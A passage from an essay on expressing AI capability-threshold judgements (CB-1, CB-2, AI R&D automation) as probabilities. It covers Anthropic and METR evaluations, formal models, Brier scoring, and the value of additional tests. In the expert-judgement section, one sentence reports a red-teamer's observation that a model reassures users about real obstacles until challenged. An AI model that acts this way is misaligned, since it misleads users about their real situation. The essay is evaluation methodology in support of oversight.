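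Anthropic publishes cut-offs for some automated CB-1 tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks with a cut-off of 0.80, and 0.58 on a virology exam where experts average 0.221. Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence that the model had reached CB-1, but treats it as if it had. The test scores are proxies for the capability, so a cut-off on them doesn't establish where the CB-1 threshold lies.

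METR's predeployment summary of Mythos 5.2 covers AI research but not biology. METR judges full automation "unlikely" but gives no probability. One reader might take that to mean 5% and another 25%, which fall on opposite sides of a 10% cut-off. The summary appeared on November 9 but gives METR's observations from September 23, and METR refers readers to its later assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information.

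Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision on this level, citing METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which he gives as a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If 3 were the top of a 90% interval that is symmetric on a log scale, the probability of a factor above 2 would be about 43%, so a best estimate just below 2 does little to settle whether the true factor is above it. The 43% is not the probability that Mythos 5.2 had reached the level, because METR's estimate comes from well-defined tasks and Anthropic's criterion also requires the acceleration to last.

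### Acting below the threshold

Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" but still restricted access to the model's dual-use biology capabilities. It also released the newest model in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

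If the probability that a model has reached a level is 15%, we can reasonably say that it probably hasn't and still act, as long as the loss from acting late is more than about six times the loss from acting early.

The LessWrong essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. A company could use probabilities to similar effect, adding cheap safeguards when the probability that a model has reached a threshold is 5% and expensive ones when it is 30%. Warning levels may be easier for outsiders to check, since a bottleneck is more concrete than a probability, but probabilities also cover bottlenecks that nobody thought to list.

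### Expert judgement or a formal model

Expert judgement can use evidence that has no obvious likelihood. METR's (2026) review of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. A benchmark curve cannot incorporate an interview, or a red-teamer's observation that a model reassures its users about real obstacles until challenged.

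Advocates of a formal model can reply that experts could supply the missing likelihood by estimating how much more probable the interview answers are if the AI model is above the threshold than if it is below. A ratio of 3 would raise the imaginary model's probability from 28% to 54%. This ratio is subjective, but so is the unstated weight experts give the interview when they reach a verdict without a formal model. A stronger objection is that the staff member has probably seen the same benchmark results, so the interview may share their error and a ratio of 3 would count some evidence twice.

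A formal model also shows how little a few ratings can establish. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. None gave it a 4, the score for insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. With a flat prior, the probability that another such expert would give a 4 is about 20%, with a 95% upper limit of 53%. The ratings are consistent with Anthropic's verdict, but most of the support for that verdict has to come from other evidence.

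The other advantage of a formal model is that people can score its probabilities later. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the imaginary model turned out to be below 145, a forecast of 0.28 would score 0.08 and a forecast of 0.85 would score 0.72. Experts can reply that they can write down probabilities too, and that the formal models in the table above can't all be right.

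Neither the experts' forecasts nor the formal model's can be scored directly against outcomes. For example, nobody is going to let a team try replacing a weapons specialist with Mythos 5.2 to see whether it can. Forecasters can instead predict something observable that bears on the capability level, such as the next panel's ratings or the result of the next uplift trial. It makes sense to have experts record a probability before they see the formal model's, publish both, and give more weight over time to whichever predicts better.

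### Placing an uncertain threshold on the scale

A formal model needs a number for T, but a definition like CB-2 doesn't provide one. Exam boards have a similar problem when they set pass marks, and they often ask a panel how a barely qualified candidate would score. AI evaluators could ask specialists how an AI model just at the level would score on tests with known curves, then use the curves to convert those scores to capability values. Verdicts on past AI models help less, because they give only a lower bound for T if no AI model has reached the level.

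Suppose the answers of ten specialists convert to an average of 145, with a standard deviation of 4. If their errors were independent, the average would have an error of 1.3. But they may all misjudge the level in the same way, so an error of 4 is safer. When the errors in capability and threshold are independent,

p = Φ((μ_C − μ_T) / √(σ_C² + σ_T²))

Uncertainty about the threshold moves every probability towards 50%. The benchmarks-only figure falls from 98% to 82%, and the figure with independent errors falls from 85% to 65%. With a shared error of 4, however, the probability rises from 28% to 38%. This is above the company's 33% cut-off, so the uncertainty is a reason to act rather than wait.

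### From a capability profile to a task

If a level requires several skills at once, there may be no single point on a general scale that represents it. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues used a posterior for several capabilities to judge whether AI systems suit workplace tasks. They estimated eight capabilities for each of six AI systems from 19,535 test questions, using ratings of how much each question demands of each capability. Separately, for each of their main activities, 410 employees divided 100 points among the capabilities that mattered most.

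The suitability of a system for an activity is a weighted average of its capabilities:

S = (Σ w_k θ_k^r)^(1/r)

Here θ_k is the level of capability k, w_k is its weight, and r controls how much strengths make up for weaknesses. If two equally weighted capabilities have levels 100 and 4, S is 52 when r = 1 and approaches 20, the geometric mean, as r approaches 0. As r becomes very negative, S approaches 4, the level of the weaker capability. Prunty and colleagues chose the geometric mean. They apply the formula to every posterior draw and also vary the weights, so each suitability score has a 95% interval.

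These scores rank systems for an activity but don't give a probability of success, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Judging whether a system reaches a threshold would need a minimum for each capability. The probability of meeting all the minimums would then be the share of posterior draws in which the system meets them all. If each of three capabilities has a 90% chance of being high enough, the joint probability can be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how the errors are related, which the draws take into account.

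The study also shows why a threshold needs an anchor. In simulations of 20 artificial systems, a model that gave each system its own intercept (a constant added to its log-odds of success) recovered relative strengths well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values, but the correlation for the overall level was only 0.12. Sharing one intercept across systems raised it to 0.98. Prunty and colleagues simulated the data with the same model they fitted, so real systems could be harder to place. None of the questions reached the highest demand level on any of the eight capabilities, which limits how high a level the profiles can establish.

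### What another evaluation is worth

Before deciding, the company can ask whether another test would pay for itself:

value = expected cost of deciding now − expected cost of deciding after the result

To calculate the second term, the company draws a capability from the posterior, simulates a test result for it, updates the posterior, picks the action with the lower expected loss and records the loss. The average over many repetitions is the expected loss after testing.

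If the threshold is fixed at 145 and the shared error is 4, the imaginary model has a 28% probability of exceeding the threshold. The company would wait, at an expected cost of about $560,000. A second work test with an independent error of 3 has a 34% chance of changing that decision and is worth about $210,000. Another benchmark as precise as ARC-AGI, with the same shared error as the first two, is worth less than $20,000. Any damage done while the test runs reduces these values, unless the company restricts access in the meantime.

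A test is useless for a decision it can't change. If the damage were $99 million, action would be justified at a 1% probability that the model had reached the capability level, and the second work test would have only about a 3% chance of changing the decision. Tests that are too easy have a similar problem. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. More tasks of the same difficulty would hardly have helped show that the model was below a threshold, and METR said it would need to develop harder ones.

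### What a published estimate should state

Unless there are grounds for issuing no estimate at all, evaluators should publish the following:

- The exact wording of the level, its date, and where the evaluators place it on the scale, with an error.
- The version of the model, the elicitation, and the date of the evidence as well as the date of publication.
- The probability that the model has reached the level, as a number.
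- The assumed shared error, and the probability under at least one larger and one smaller value. For the imaginary model, that would be 0.28, with a range from 0.14 to 0.57.
- The evidence that entered through judgement, and how far it moved the probability.
- The probability at which action is due, and the cost ratio behind it.
- The result that would have changed the decision, preferably written down before testing.
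- Who could edit the text. METR drafted its summary of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version, all of which the summary discloses.
- A prediction that others can check, such as the share of work that professionals will accept in the next test, with a date for scoring it.
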